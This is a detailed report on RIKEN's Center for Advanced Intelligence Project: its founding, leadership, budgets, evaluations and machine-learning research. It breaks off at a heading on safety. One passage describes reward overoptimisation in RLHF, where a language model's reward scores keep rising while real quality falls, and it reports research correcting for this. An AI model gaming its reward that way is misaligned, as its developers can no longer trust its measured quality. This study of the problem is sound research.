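# RIKEN's Center for Advanced Intelligence Project under Masashi Sugiyama

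## The centre, its director and its research groups

The RIKEN Center for Advanced Intelligence Project (AIP) is a national research centre for artificial intelligence in Tokyo. It mainly studies machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by people. It belongs to RIKEN, a research institute funded by Japan's Ministry of Education, Culture, Sports, Science and Technology (MEXT). The act that governs RIKEN, the Government of Japan's *国立研究開発法人理化学研究所法* (2002), makes it a National Research and Development Agency, a kind of public corporation. Its purpose under the act is to raise the level of science and technology through research in every field except those that belong to the humanities alone. Makoto Gonokami, a former president of the University of Tokyo, became RIKEN's president in April 2022 (RIKEN, 2022).

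RIKEN founded AIP in April 2016, and the machine learning researcher Masashi Sugiyama has been its only director. Its money came from the AIP Project, a MEXT programme for fiscal years 2016 to 2025 that also funded separate grants to outside researchers. In the programme's name, AIP stands for Advanced Integrated Intelligence Platform.

### Why Japan wanted a centre in 2016

RIKEN's *革新知能統合研究センターの研究開発*, a chapter of the institute's centenary history, places the founding in the middle of an AI boom. The ministry's own case rested mostly on the economy. MEXT's *AIP*, an outline of the programme, pointed to the data piling up in many fields, to the growing number and quality of sensors, to growing cyber threats and to what it called the biggest technical breakthrough in AI for fifty years. Japan's workforce was shrinking and its population ageing, and the ministry hoped that AI would raise productivity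 and improve medical and nursing care. It gave the new centre five aims:

- basic AI technology that draws on the principles of human thought
- faster progress in several sciences, through AI and large data sets
- applications with social and economic value
- responses to the ethical and social problems that AI brings
- training for data scientists and cybersecurity specialists

AIP was one of three national centres, each under a different ministry. In *理化学研究所革新知能統合研究センターの挑戦*, an essay on AIP's first year, Sugiyama (2017) explained how the centres divided the work under a strategy council chaired by Yuichiro Anzai. The economy ministry's centre, part of the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, took industrial uses and AI that is compatible with human intelligence. The communications ministry's institute took language processing and research combining brain science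 with communications. Sugiyama wanted AIP to complement both, so he focused it on mathematical basics, meaning the next generation of methods that scientists and companies would need before they could apply AI.

That is quite different from the first aim in the ministry's outline, which mentions human thought. But the choice has lasted, and AIP still has a team of pure mathematicians, including number theorists and topologists, who work on problems that arise in machine learning.

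Sugiyama (2026) later supported the case for the centre by counting the papers from all of Japan at three leading machine learning conferences in 2015: eight at NeurIPS, nine at ICML and one at ICLR. The figures appear in *理研AIPセンター 10年の振り返りと今後の方向性*, his ten-year review for the MEXT advisory committee on information science (the Information Committee). These are plain counts and very small for an economy of Japan's size, though a director making the case for his centre has reason to choose a low starting point.

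Sugiyama (2016) dated the centre's creation to 14 April 2016 in *AIP*, a presentation to evaluators at the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI), the Cabinet Office body that reviews large national research projects. On the day of the presentation, 27 May, Sugiyama was still director-designate, and the roboticist Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University was special adviser-designate. The centre did not begin full activity until fiscal 2017, based around a new office in Tokyo's Nihonbashi district. It also has sites on other campuses, including those of Tohoku, Nagoya, Kyoto and Kyushu universities.

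### Masashi Sugiyama

Sugiyama was in his early forties when he became director. According to the biography on his university home page, he received a doctorate in computer science from Tokyo Institute of Technology in 2001. He taught there as assistant and then associate professor until 2014, when he moved to the University of Tokyo as professor. During his years at Tokyo Institute of Technology, he also held research stays at a Fraunhofer institute in Berlin (2003 to 2004) and at the University of Edinburgh (2006). In 2015, the year before the centre opened, he was a programme chair of NeurIPS. He received the Japan Academy Medal in 2017 and, in 2022, a commendation from the education minister for his work on weakly supervised learning, in which models are trained with poor or partial labels.

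Sugiyama is a theorist whose books deal with learning from imperfect information, which means training a model when labels are missing, wrong or partial, or when the training data differ from the data the model is used on. One book covers learning when conditions change between training and use, another covers estimating the ratio between two probability distributions, and a third, from 2022, covers weak supervision.

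Sugiyama holds five posts at once. He is:

- director of AIP
- director of its Mathematical Intelligence Group
- director of the Imperfect Information Learning Team within that group
- head of the Computing Support and Operations Unit, which runs the processors and storage that all the teams share
- professor at the University of Tokyo

The page for Sugiyama's own team, RIKEN AIP's *Masashi Sugiyama (Ph.D.)*, lists six research scientists and postdoctoral researchers and sixteen visiting scientists. The other members are students and part-time workers.

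### Who decides what

The centre has four formal levels of leadership. Below the centre director are two deputy directors, Naonori Ueda and Taro Hokugo, followed by group directors, who oversee the directors of individual research teams. Some people hold posts at several levels. Sugiyama is the centre director, a group director and, within that group, the director of the Imperfect Information Learning Team. Ueda is a deputy director and also directs the Domain Intelligence Group and its disaster team. Hokugo heads no research group or team.

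Public documents give only an outline of the director's powers. According to RIKEN's job notice *Seeking Coordinators or Managers (25-795)* (2025), the director and deputy director decide management policy, and the Office of the Center Director turns it into action plans. The office's staff handle recruitment, budgets, contracts, information security, outside funding and public relations. The notice describes most of this work as assisting the director, and it mentions no decision that the director makes alone. RIKEN AIP's *Organization* page, which still shows the groups as they were before April 2026, dates the office to April 2018 and names Akira Takahashi as its head.

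The centre's independence is limited because RIKEN is the employer and issues the contracts. Applicants for the two posts in that notice had to have their letters of recommendation addressed to Gonokami as RIKEN's president. Sugiyama's appointment as director has no published end date, and the team page lists both the directorship and his professorship as "Present".

Terms for team directors vary across RIKEN. RIKEN's *Seeking a Team Director (W25020)* (2025), for a post at its centre for theoretical and mathematical sciences, offered a one-year contract, renewable after evaluation until March 2032. RIKEN kept the right to shorten that period if the centre closed or the budget changed. In contrast, Tsuboi (2023), in *RIKEN AIP チームリーダー(研究室主宰者)(無期雇用職)募集(M24N05)*, forwarded to a mathematicians' mailing list an AIP advertisement for a permanent post as team leader, the older name for a team director.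 The difference matters because AIP began as a ten-year project, and the value of a renewable contract depends on the centre's prospects.

Lower-ranking researchers have less job security. RIKEN's *Seeking a Research Scientist or a Postdoctoral Researcher (26-371)* (2026), a job notice for one of the mathematical teams, offers one-year contracts renewable for up to seven years. Some of the turnover is intentional. Sugiyama's review describes AIP as a gateway for advanced AI researchers. It reports that the centre hired 321 full-time staff between 2016 and 2025, most of them young, and had 224 departures to universities, companies and other institutes by the end of that period.

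### The groups before and after April 2026

For its first ten years, AIP had three research groups. The Generic Technology Research Group, under Sugiyama, studied why deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) works and devised new general-purpose methods. Ueda's Goal-Oriented Technology Research Group applied such methods to particular problems, including cancer diagnosis, earthquakes, the marking of written exam answers and molecular design. The Artificial Intelligence in Society Research Group (the Society group), under Koiti Hasida, worked on ethics, law and social impact, and also had technical teams on privacy and security.

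Three new groups replaced these in April 2026. Sugiyama presented the change to the Information Committee as a way to speed up research. The centre's April 2026 pamphlet, *RIKEN Center for Advanced Intelligence Project*, describes the groups' work. The Mathematical Intelligence Group, again led by Sugiyama, studies the mathematical principles of machine learning to make AI more reliable, interpretable and safe. Ueda's Domain Intelligence Group builds the theories and laws of particular sciences into the design and training of AI models. The Physical Intelligence Group works on systems that perceive and act in the real world, especially robots. Its director, Tatsuya Harada, previously ran a team on AI for medical diagnosis and treatment.

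The July 2025 edition of RIKEN AIP's *RIKEN Center for Advanced Intelligence Project* lists every team under the old structure, and comparing it with the April 2026 chart shows where each one went. The table counts the AI Safety and Reliability Unit as a team, although a unit ranks below a team.

| Group until March 2026 | Teams in 2018 | Teams in 2025 | Now in Mathematical (Sugiyama) | Now in Domain (Ueda) | Now in Physical (Harada) | No longer on the chart |
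|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic Technology (Sugiyama) | 21 | 16 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Goal-Oriented Technology (Ueda) | 24 | 24 | 0 | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| Society (Hasida) | 7 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| All | 52 | 46 | 17 | 14 | 7 | 8 |

The reorganisation created no new teams. All 38 on the April 2026 chart already existed in July 2025 under the same heads, and only Harada's changed its name, from Machine Intelligence for Medical Engineering to Real-World Intelligence. Sugiyama's group kept 15 of its 16 teams, and Minh Ha Quang, who headed the other, now works in Sugiyama's own team. The Physical group's teams came almost entirely from Ueda's group. The Society group lost three of its six teams, the largest proportion of any group, and is the only one without a successor.

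The number of teams at AIP fell from 52 in 2018 to 35 in 2022, mainly because the Generic group shrank from 21 teams to 12. By 2025 the total had risen to 46, with most of the growth in the final year. The reorganisation then reduced it to 38, three more than at its lowest point in 2022.

### The team directors

The centre has many teams, so this section covers only the eight people below, who lead the work closest to reliable and safe AI or to its underlying mathematics. All eight were on the roster on RIKEN's website on 30 July 2026.

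Four are in the Mathematical group and work mainly on theory:

- **Taiji Suzuki** (Deep Learning Theory Team) asks how a model can learn more accurately from fewer examples. His team proves results about generalisation, meaning how well a trained model does on data it has not seen, and about how fast training methods settle on an answer.
- **Mohammad Emtiyaz Khan** (Adaptive Bayesian Intelligence Team) wants AI that adapts quickly and continually, as people and animals do, without enormous data sets and energy use. Bayesian methods suit this because they treat what a model has learned as a set of probabilities, which new evidence can revise.
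- **Shohei Shimizu** (Causal Inference Team) works on causal discovery, the attempt to find out what causes what from data that did not come from a randomised experiment.
- **Akiko Takeda** (Continuous Optimization Team) designs efficient algorithms for finding the best solution to a mathematical problem under given constraints. Training a model is one such problem, and her team takes others from control engineering and operations research.

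Kentaro Inui and Hitomi Yanaka lead language research teams in different groups. Inui's Natural Language Understanding Team, in the Domain group, used to describe its task as teaching computers to assess human writing. By 2026 its focus had shifted to new kinds of language model whose inner workings would support guarantees about their behaviour, with explanations suited to different users. Yanaka's Explainable AI Team, in the Physical group, draws on the humanities and the sciences to study how large language models process meaning and draw inferences, so that a system can give reasons a person would accept. The team is an odd fit in the Physical group, which otherwise works mostly on robots. It moved there with the other teams that left Ueda's old group.

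Jun Sakuma and Hiromi Arai were both in the Society group before the reorganisation separated them. Sakuma's AI Security and Privacy Team, now in the Physical group, develops ways to keep private or confidential information from leaking when AI systems make decisions. Arai's AI Safety and Reliability Unit, now in the Mathematical group, works on privacy and fairness with methods from machine learning, computer security and the study of how people use computers. Her unit is the only part of the centre's chart with "safety" in its name.

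## Ministry funding, evaluations and the director's case on AI policy

### Where the money came from

MEXT funded the AIP Project in two ways. It gave RIKEN a subsidy reserved for the AIP centre, and it supported researchers at universities and other institutes through the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST). JST paid for competitive awards in AI and related fields with part of its operating grant, the general funding that a ministry gives a public agency each year. MEXT's *Science for AI／Science of AIの推進について* (2026), a draft on research policy with the current budget attached, lists JST team awards at 150 to 500 million yen over five and a half years and individual awards at about 40 million yen over three and a half years.

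The two routes share some people. Ueda, Harada and Ichiro Takeuchi, who heads a team in AIP's Domain group, each supervise one of JST's research areas in 2026.

The table gives the centre's initial budget for each fiscal year, which in Japan begins in April. The figures up to 2021 come from CSTI's *「AIP:人工知能/ビッグデータ/IoT/サイバーセキュリティ統合プロジェクト」の中間評価結果* (2022), and the later ones from MEXT's budget papers.

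| Fiscal year | Centre's budget (million yen) | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,450 | |
| 2017 | 2,950 | |
| 2018 | 3,051 | |
| 2019 | 3,051 | |
| 2020 | 3,249 | |
| 2021 | 3,249 | plus 320 in a supplementary budget |
| 2022 | 3,249 | |
| 2023 | 3,249 | MEXT had requested 3,801 |
| 2024 | 3,077 | draft budget |
| 2025 | 2,800 | rounded |
| 2026 | 2,700 | rounded estimate |

The project's funding over ten years totals about 29 billion yen. Some official tables show higher figures because they include later additions. The Information Committee's January 2023 summary lists 3,576 million yen for fiscal 2021, which includes supplementary funding. It also lists 3,521 million yen for fiscal 2018, 470 million more than the initial budget, with no explanation for the difference.

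In fiscal 2021 AIP spent 1,680 million yen on rent, services, outsourced software and similar costs, 1,520 million on staff and 279 million on equipment. The supplementary money was for upgrading the centre's computers, but the worldwide chip shortage delayed some of that work until the following year. Because AIP was closing and merging teams while its budget held steady, the subsidy per team head rose from 53 million yen in fiscal 2019 to a planned 108 million in fiscal 2022.

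The subsidy ended with the project in March 2026. Since then, RIKEN has funded the centre from its own operating grant, and MEXT estimates AIP's share at 2.7 billion yen. The centre no longer has a fixed end date, but it probably depends more on RIKEN's management, since the grant covers the whole institute. MEXT still presents the centre and the JST awards together under the AIP Project's name. Between fiscal 2023 and 2026, the centre's budget fell by 17%, while JST's part rose by 24%, from 7.6 to 9.4 billion yen.

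### What the evaluators asked for

The Information Committee carried out the first full evaluation in June 2020. Six of its 22 members had ties to AIP and took no part, among them Ueda, Inui and Koji Tsuda, another AIP team head. The committee used three criteria:

- necessity: whether the centre's aims were new and ambitious, and whether its plans fitted government policy
- effectiveness: whether its work led to scientific discoveries and trained researchers
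- efficiency: whether its plans and organisation suited its goals

The committee rated AIP highly on all three and recommended that the project continue. It was impressed by how quickly Sugiyama had brought together researchers from Japan and abroad, many of them in part-time posts. But its advice was much more critical than its ratings. It wanted AIP to produce a new strategy quickly, and it warned that paper counts could not measure what the government wanted from the centre. According to MEXT's later summary, members also complained that AIP had no clear overall vision, seemed to treat anything connected with AI as its subject, and could look like a collection of independent researchers with a shared label.

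In March 2022, CSTI reviewed AIP under a lighter procedure, in which it judges the ministry's evaluation instead of the research itself. AIP was the first project to go through this procedure. CSTI approved of the ministry's methods but said it was unclear how objectively the Information Committee had applied each criterion.

CSTI's expert panel went further. It did not accept that AIP was necessary merely because government documents call AI important, and asked which topics needed support and what kind. It accepted that individual projects had gone well, but asked for evidence of an effect on Japanese research as a whole and for an explanation of how a latecomer could lead in competition with the United States and China. It also noted that the ministry's evaluation had praised AIP's recruitment without assessing its working conditions, an issue CSTI had raised before the project began.

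In its reply, *AIPプロジェクトに関するCSTI中間評価に関するご報告と今後の対応について* (2022), MEXT promised better indicators and a debate about what should follow the project. Its candidates for new indicators were papers at four leading conferences and the numbers of foreign interns, student assistants and company staff who trained at AIP. These are easy to count but leave the panel's question about the country as a whole unanswered, and conference papers were the sort of measure that the Information Committee had distrusted in 2020.

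AIP's record against its existing targets was mixed. By fiscal 2020 it had 24 patents against a target of 14, but only one field trial against a target of two. That year, the first of the pandemic, it produced 459 papers and talks against a target of 1,100. It reached its target of three field trials in fiscal 2021, but the goal for the end of the project was ten.

An outside expert in the government's 2022 spending review thought that a project more than five years old should be putting its technology to use. The expert found too little information about its work with companies or its effects on society, and judged its results real but insufficient. MEXT replied that it would reset the targets. Sugiyama's 2026 review gives examples of products instead of reporting progress toward the goal of ten trials. One substantial example is a system that helps doctors check the hearts of unborn babies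 by ultrasound. It was approved as a medical device, and Fujitsu put it on sale in 2025.

RIKEN has its own advisory council for AIP, which met in May 2023 under Klaus-Robert Müller, a machine learning researcher at the Technical University of Berlin. Its nine members urged RIKEN to make AIP permanent, fund it from the operating budget and keep it as a standalone centre. They warned that AIP would otherwise lose talented researchers and struggle to recover. They also criticised the lack of a clear path to a permanent post and recommended higher pay. They recommended closer work with the government on AI regulation too, and thought the Society group had the expertise for it. Sugiyama presented these findings to the Information Committee in February 2024.

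By then the committee had reached a similar view of the uncertainty, acknowledging in its January 2024 terms of review that the lack of a decision about AIP's future was already making it hard to start projects and hire researchers. The same month, MEXT reported on AIP's response to the 2020 evaluation. The centre had cut the number of its teams, and in 2023 it had added two, on causal inference and sequential decisions. On vision, MEXT named broad goals, such as general-purpose methods with international recognition, and pointed to the growth in conference papers. This did little to answer the committee, which had asked for a strategy and doubted the value of counting papers.

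In March 2024 the Information Committee decided, on fairly loose conditions, that AIP should continue after the project ended. AIP should state its goals as a centre more clearly while leaving researchers free to follow their own ideas, and it should be able to react quickly to new technology. RIKEN should set up a function to oversee AI research across the institute. The committee also wanted AIP to help Japan's new AI Safety Institute, and it called for better pay and terms of employment. It did not set the length of the next phase.

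One evaluation remained: CSTI's timetable put the ministry's final assessment of the project in 2026.

### Papers, departures and company partners

Papers at machine learning conferences are central to Sugiyama's case that AIP has succeeded. AIP had 21 papers at NeurIPS in 2020, which MEXT described as the most from any Japanese institution for the second year running. It had 46 in 2025, compared with eight from all of Japan in 2015. RIKEN AIP (2026) featured the 46 papers most prominently in its activity report. From 2020 to 2026, AIP's papers rose from four to 34 at ICLR and from 18 to 35 at ICML.

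The increase is real, but the comparison with 2015 may overstate it because the conferences themselves have grown very fast. Sugiyama's 2024 slides list 3,391 submissions to ICLR for 2022 and 4,966 for 2023, a rise of 46%, while AIP's papers there fell from 12 to seven. His 2026 review gives AIP's counts without conference totals, so the counts alone cannot show whether AIP's share has risen.

In December 2023 AIP had 137 full-time researchers and 284 visiting researchers. Sugiyama does not explain whether a paper counts if its only AIP author is a visitor whose main job is at a university. If it does, some of the total is work that Japanese universities would have produced without AIP. The 2015 baseline is also uncertain, at least for ICML. Sugiyama gives nine Japanese papers for that year, while MEXT, citing a government survey, gives three.

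The number of highly rated papers has not kept pace. Conferences select a few per cent of accepted papers for talks or special mention, and Sugiyama lists nine such papers from AIP at NeurIPS in 2020 and four in 2025. Prizes and invitations are perhaps better evidence of AIP's standing than either count. AIP researchers won an outstanding paper award at ICLR in 2021, and in 2023 Sugiyama became the first Japanese researcher to give a keynote there. He joined ICML's board in 2025.

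Sugiyama counts the 224 departures to other employers as a success. About half, 114, were postdoctoral researchers, and many of those who left took good university posts in Japan and abroad. But the timing suggests that some left because the project was about to end. Forty people left in fiscal 2025, the most in any year, including five of the ten team heads who left during the decade. In February 2024 Sugiyama had told the Information Committee that good people were leaving for that reason. The figures don't distinguish them from people who would have left anyway.

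The joint research with 69 companies is likewise a ten-year total, and it does not show how much each partnership involved. AIP had joint research with 39 companies in fiscal 2018 and 25 in fiscal 2022. Part of the decline occurred because, from 2021, AIP reclassified some of this work as technical advice, which had 15 cases in fiscal 2022. The two total 40, so AIP's work with industry stayed about level, with more of it as advice. The partners included the railway company JR East, which adopted a deep learning model for inspecting its tracks.

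### Where Sugiyama thinks Japan can compete

Sugiyama set out his views on national policy in February 2024, when he asked the Information Committee to support a successor to AIP that he called "Advanced AIP". He began by saying that the new generative systems had made AI far more useful to society but were often inaccurate, and that the foundation models behind them (large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks) needed enormous resources.

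Sugiyama wanted Japan to keep building on its existing theory until it reached a level that nobody else could copy, rather than try to outspend the American companies. AIP's strengths, in his account, were the mathematical analysis of deep learning and learning from poor labels, a field it had helped to open up. He also wanted Japan to develop models for particular fields that learn more accurately with less computing power. He argued that most of the real world cannot be simulated, so there was plenty of room for systems that cope with conditions nobody has modelled.

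Sugiyama also objected that people with different needs and opinions all use the same model, which typically gives the most probable answer. He wanted personal systems that learn from their users while the users learn from them.

This is a sensible strategy for a country with good mathematicians and less money for computing. Its weak point is the idea that nobody could copy the results. AIP publishes its theorems and algorithms at international conferences, where companies with much larger computers can read and use them. Theory may well give Japan influence and skilled people, but it is less clear how it would give it a lasting lead in products.

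The other half of Sugiyama's case concerned talent, as Japan has a serious shortage of people in computing. He wanted AIP to employ more students and young researchers, support students financially from the master's level and help more women take doctorates. He also proposed joint appointments for researchers at foreign universities and companies, and more stable jobs, though job stability depended more on the ministry and RIKEN than on him.

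In written comments for the same meeting, some committee members similarly suggested that Japan should offer an alternative to the brute force of current generative AI, such as networks of specialised models. They also said that privacy rules make it difficult to use Japanese data, a problem that Sugiyama's slides hardly touched. One suggestion was federated learning, which trains a model across many sites without collecting their data in one place.

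In its March 2024 paper, the committee was franker about Japan's position, noting that American companies were at the centre of the competition and that many critics thought Japan was a lap behind. It agreed with Sugiyama about the value of AIP's mathematics, but insisted that AIP also continue its applied work and choose only pioneering applications.

### Why the groups changed in 2026

The plan for the 2026 reorganisation was largely Sugiyama's own. In the same presentation, he proposed three pillars, called Mathematical, Domain and Physical Intelligence. The committee gave the design official backing in a paper the following month, which adopted three closely matching research directions, and AIP's groups took the pillars' names in April 2026.

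The committee and Sugiyama differed in emphasis on one point, the ethical and social problems of AI. The committee kept these as one of its five main themes, while Sugiyama treated safety, ethics and law as shared work for all three pillars, which left no separate place for the Society group. Less than a year earlier, the advisory council had called the combination of basic research, applications and social impact "unique and necessary".

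In May 2026 Sugiyama gave the Information Committee a reason for each new group:

- Mathematical: machine learning had moved to very large models that predict well but leave many basic questions open, and theory could make them more efficient and better able to adapt to change.
- Domain: a model can make accurate predictions that conflict with the known laws of a science.
- Physical: Japan's workforce is ageing and shrinking, so it needs robots, and the United States and China were moving quickly on foundation models for them.

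The third reason marks a change from 2024, when Sugiyama concentrated on theory and on using less computing power. He now wanted Japan to drastically speed up its own work on foundation models for robots, in direct competition with the two countries that spend the most. He still proposed ways to use less computing power, such as dividing models so that robots can run them on limited hardware. But the work on robot models needs large amounts of data from real machines, and the centre is starting it with a smaller budget than it had in 2020.

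MEXT's draft of June 2026 supports much of what Sugiyama had argued. It accompanies AI for Science, the government's programme for using AI to speed up and change scientific research. MEXT wants to add two kinds of work: "Science for AI", which uses mathematics, physics and other sciences to improve AI, and "Science of AI", which studies how AI systems work, what their limits are and how people can predict and control them. Possible research topics include interpretability, safety and alignment. The ministry argues that to avoid depending on other countries, Japan has to understand AI as well as use it, and that theory needs steady, long-term support.

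AIP is only one of eight institutions that the draft presents as examples of such work, and the National Institute of Informatics has received more new money. The institute, which builds open language models to study their transparency and reliability, received 800 million yen for this work in the fiscal 2026 budget and another 4.7 billion yen in the previous year's supplementary budget, together about twice AIP's annual budget. MEXT had also not settled the question CSTI's panel raised in 2022 about how Japan could lead as a latecomer. The draft's first item for discussion is what Japan's strengths are.

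## Research on reliable AI and what the leaders mean by safety

Sugiyama thinks Japan's strengths lie in the mathematics of learning from imperfect information, which has been his field since well before AIP existed. Its methods include importance weighting, for training data that differ from the data a model is used on, and positive-unlabelled learning, for data in which one kind of label is missing.

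### Importance weighting

A model's average error on its training data is misleading if the mix of cases changes later. Suppose a model gets 5% of cases wrong in group A and 30% in group B. If A makes up 80% of the training data, the training error is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. If A makes up only 20% of the cases in use, the error rises to 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 30% = 25%.

Importance weighting multiplies each training example's loss (the penalty for a mistake) by

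w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x)

An example's weight is how common such examples are in use, divided by how common they are in training. Group A gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 and group B a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The weighted training error is then 0.8 × 0.25 × 5% + 0.2 × 4 × 30% = 25%, which equals the true error in use and requires no newly labeled data to calculate. Training on the weighted loss produces a model that gives up some accuracy on A to gain accuracy on B.

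The weights are hard to find because nobody knows either probability for images or text. *Importance Weighting Can Help Large Language Models Self-Improve* (2024) cites papers that Sugiyama co-wrote in 2007 as sources for the two-step procedure of estimating the weights and then training with them. He won a prize from the education minister in 2014 for his later work on estimating the ratio of the two probabilities.

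The method becomes unreliable when the weights are extreme. If group B made up 1% of the training data and 80% of the cases in use, each B example would get a weight of 80. In a training set of 1,000 people, ten would account for four-fifths of the total weight, and a couple of wrong labels among them could make the model inaccurate. If B were missing from the training data, there would be no B examples to weight. Developers can make the weights less extreme, but that brings back some of the original bias.

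*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that any method for text has to turn it into numbers first, and that the weights cannot correct for whatever the numbers leave out.

### Learning from positive and unlabelled data

A bank may have a list of confirmed frauds and a huge pile of transactions that nobody has checked. Ordinary training would need confirmed honest transactions as well. Positive-unlabelled learning does without them, provided the developer knows π, the share of positives (here, frauds) in the whole population. The expected loss, or risk, of a model f is

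πE_P[l(f,+1)] + E_U[l(f,−1)] − πE_P[l(f,−1)]

E_P is an average over the known positives, E_U is an average over the unlabelled cases, and l(f,+1) is the loss when the right answer is "positive". The term πE_P[l(f,+1)] counts the positives the model misses. E_U[l(f,−1)] treats every unlabelled case as a negative, so it wrongly penalises the model for each hidden positive it finds. Subtracting πE_P[l(f,−1)] cancels that penalty.

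If π = 0.3 and a model labels 90% of the known positives and 34% of the unlabelled cases as positive, the 10% of positives it misses contribute 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The unlabelled cases contribute 0.34, and the correction subtracts 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The error rate is therefore 0.03 + 0.34 − 0.27 = 0.10, or 10%.

A wrong π greatly distorts the calculated error. With the same model and data, a developer who believed π was 0.4 would calculate an error of 2%, while one who believed it was 0.2 would calculate 18%.

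The estimate can also fall below zero, which is impossible for a real error rate. A very flexible model can memorise its training data, labelling every known positive correctly and every unlabelled case as negative. The formula then gives 0 + 0 − 0.3 = −0.30, and training pushes the model towards this result. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, including Sugiyama, proposed a simple repair in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (2017). The last two terms together estimate the error on negatives, so the new formula replaces their sum with zero whenever it falls below zero. This makes the estimate slightly too high on average, but the bias shrinks very fast as the data grow. In a test on handwritten digits, with 100 labelled positives and 59,900 unlabelled images, the old method overfitted badly, while the repaired one ended with the lowest error on new data.

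*Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) says this line of work "revolutionized the field". Wang, Wu and colleagues on Sugiyama's own team were more cautious about the field's progress in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025). They compared the available algorithms under the same conditions and found that none performed best in every case and that some early, simple ones still did well. They also found that many researchers had tuned their algorithms using negative examples, which positive-unlabeled learning assumes are unavailable.

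Wang and colleagues also found that the formula can fail depending on how people collect the data, because it assumes that the unlabelled pile is a fair sample of the population. If someone takes half of the positives out of the pile to label them, the share of positives in the pile falls from 30% to about 18%. The formula would then put the error of the model in the example at about 0.1%, when it is still 10%. The team offers a correction, but the developer must know how the data were collected to use it.

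### Applying the methods to language models

In May 2026 Sugiyama told the Information Committee that his group would apply its theories of weak supervision and robust learning to the later stages of training foundation models. His team had already started. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses importance weighting to address a well-known fault in how developers train chatbots.

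In that kind of training, people compare pairs of responses from a language model, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which response they prefer. The developer then trains the language model to get high scores from the reward model. As the language model changes, its responses become less like the ones people compared, so the scores become unreliable and keep rising while the real quality stalls or falls.

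The team saw this as a mismatch between training and use, and periodically retrained the reward model on the old comparisons with new weights. Each pair's weight is the probability that the current language model would give both responses, divided by the probability that the original model would. If the current model is three times as likely as the original to give one response and twice as likely to give the other, the pair gets a weight of 6. Estimating these probabilities is usually difficult, but here the language models output them directly.

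A larger reward model compared the responses, which avoided the cost of human judges. The table shows how often it scored the trained model's response higher than a reference response.

| Task | Model | Best other method | Weighted method, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 75.4% |
| Summaries | Pythia 6.9B | 71.5% | 79.8% |
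| Summaries | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Chat | Pythia 1B | 23.6% | 24.5% |
| Chat | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 69.5% |

The gain is 8 to 11 percentage points on summaries but only 1 or 2 on chat. Only the Pythia 1B result on summaries is an average of several runs, so the small differences on chat may be noise. All the models are small by current standards.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the weighting. Developers normally penalise a language model for drifting from its starting point, and Ackermann and colleagues moved that starting point forward at each stage. In a single run on summaries, standard training scored 59.6%, standard training with the moving starting point 67.5%, and the full method 71.7%, so the moving starting point alone produced nearly two-thirds of the improvement. The weights were also almost equal, because the team raised each one to the power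 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into about 1.01. The theory covers the full weights, so the experiments support a much milder correction than it describes.

In *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift*, Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues (2025) used weights for a related problem, in which a developer has many human preferences but only a small sample that matches how the model will be used. One of their tests started with a mixture of harmless and harmful responses, all helpful, and gave more weight to the harmless ones. The team's poster reports an average gain of about 4% over the standard method, with worse results as the gap between training and use grew.

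### Chain of thought and the parity problem

Suzuki's team studies why learning succeeds. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, presented at ICLR in 2025, Kim and Suzuki (2024) studied a problem that is easy to state but very hard to learn from examples. Each input is a string of bits, and the answer depends on whether a hidden subset of them contains an even or odd number of ones. A guess that gets all but one member of the subset right still does no better than chance. Gradient training, which improves a model through many small adjustments, therefore has almost no information about which adjustments to make.

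Kim and Suzuki proved that without intermediate steps, a broad class of gradient methods cannot solve the puzzle within a number of updates that grows with the length of the input. The proof assumes small worst-case errors in the gradients and excludes methods that compare examples with one another, as ordinary algebra does to solve the puzzle quickly.

They then let a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of today's language models, write out intermediate results. It combines a subset of 32 bits in pairs to get 16 results, then eight, four, two and one. If training supplies the correct earlier results at each step, one update is enough. If the model has to build on its own results, it needs five updates for 32 bits and a check that stops it from building on useless steps.

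The experiments used 100,000 strings of 64 bits. With a subset of 32 bits, the model trained only on final answers learned nothing, and the one with intermediate steps but no safeguard became unstable. Both versions that followed the theory solved the puzzle.

Sugiyama presented this to the Information Committee as a large improvement in the efficiency of AI learning, which overstates the result. It concerns one artificial puzzle, and the researchers had to know the right intermediate answers to train the model on them. It does give an exact reason why training on steps can succeed where training on answers fails, and others have built on it. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) showed that a one-layer model trained on an easier puzzle can solve a version of parity step by step with no further training. Neither result addresses whether the reasoning a large language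 model writes down is the reasoning that produced its answer.

### A defence against model merging

Sakuma's team works on security. Developers often adapt the same public model to different tasks, and anyone can then merge two of the adapted versions, even if the licence forbids it, by combining their parameters, the numbers set during training. This costs almost nothing and gives one model both skills. In *Disrupting Model Merging*, presented at the computer vision conference ICCV, Wei, Yu and Sakuma (2025) described what they call the first defence that prevents merging instead of detecting it afterwards. The owner rearranges and rescales parts of the model so that it works exactly as before on its own but performs badly once merged. They tested the idea on image classification, image generation and text classification.

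The purpose is to protect the owner's intellectual property from the person doing the merging. In his slides, Sugiyama instead describes it as a defence against a malicious model getting mixed in during merging. That would be closer to a safety problem, but it is not the threat the paper addresses.

The defence may not last. *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (2025) reported a rival method that does more damage to merged models but slightly reduces the original model's accuracy. *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) then found that an attacker can undo defences of this general type.

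### What the leaders say about safety

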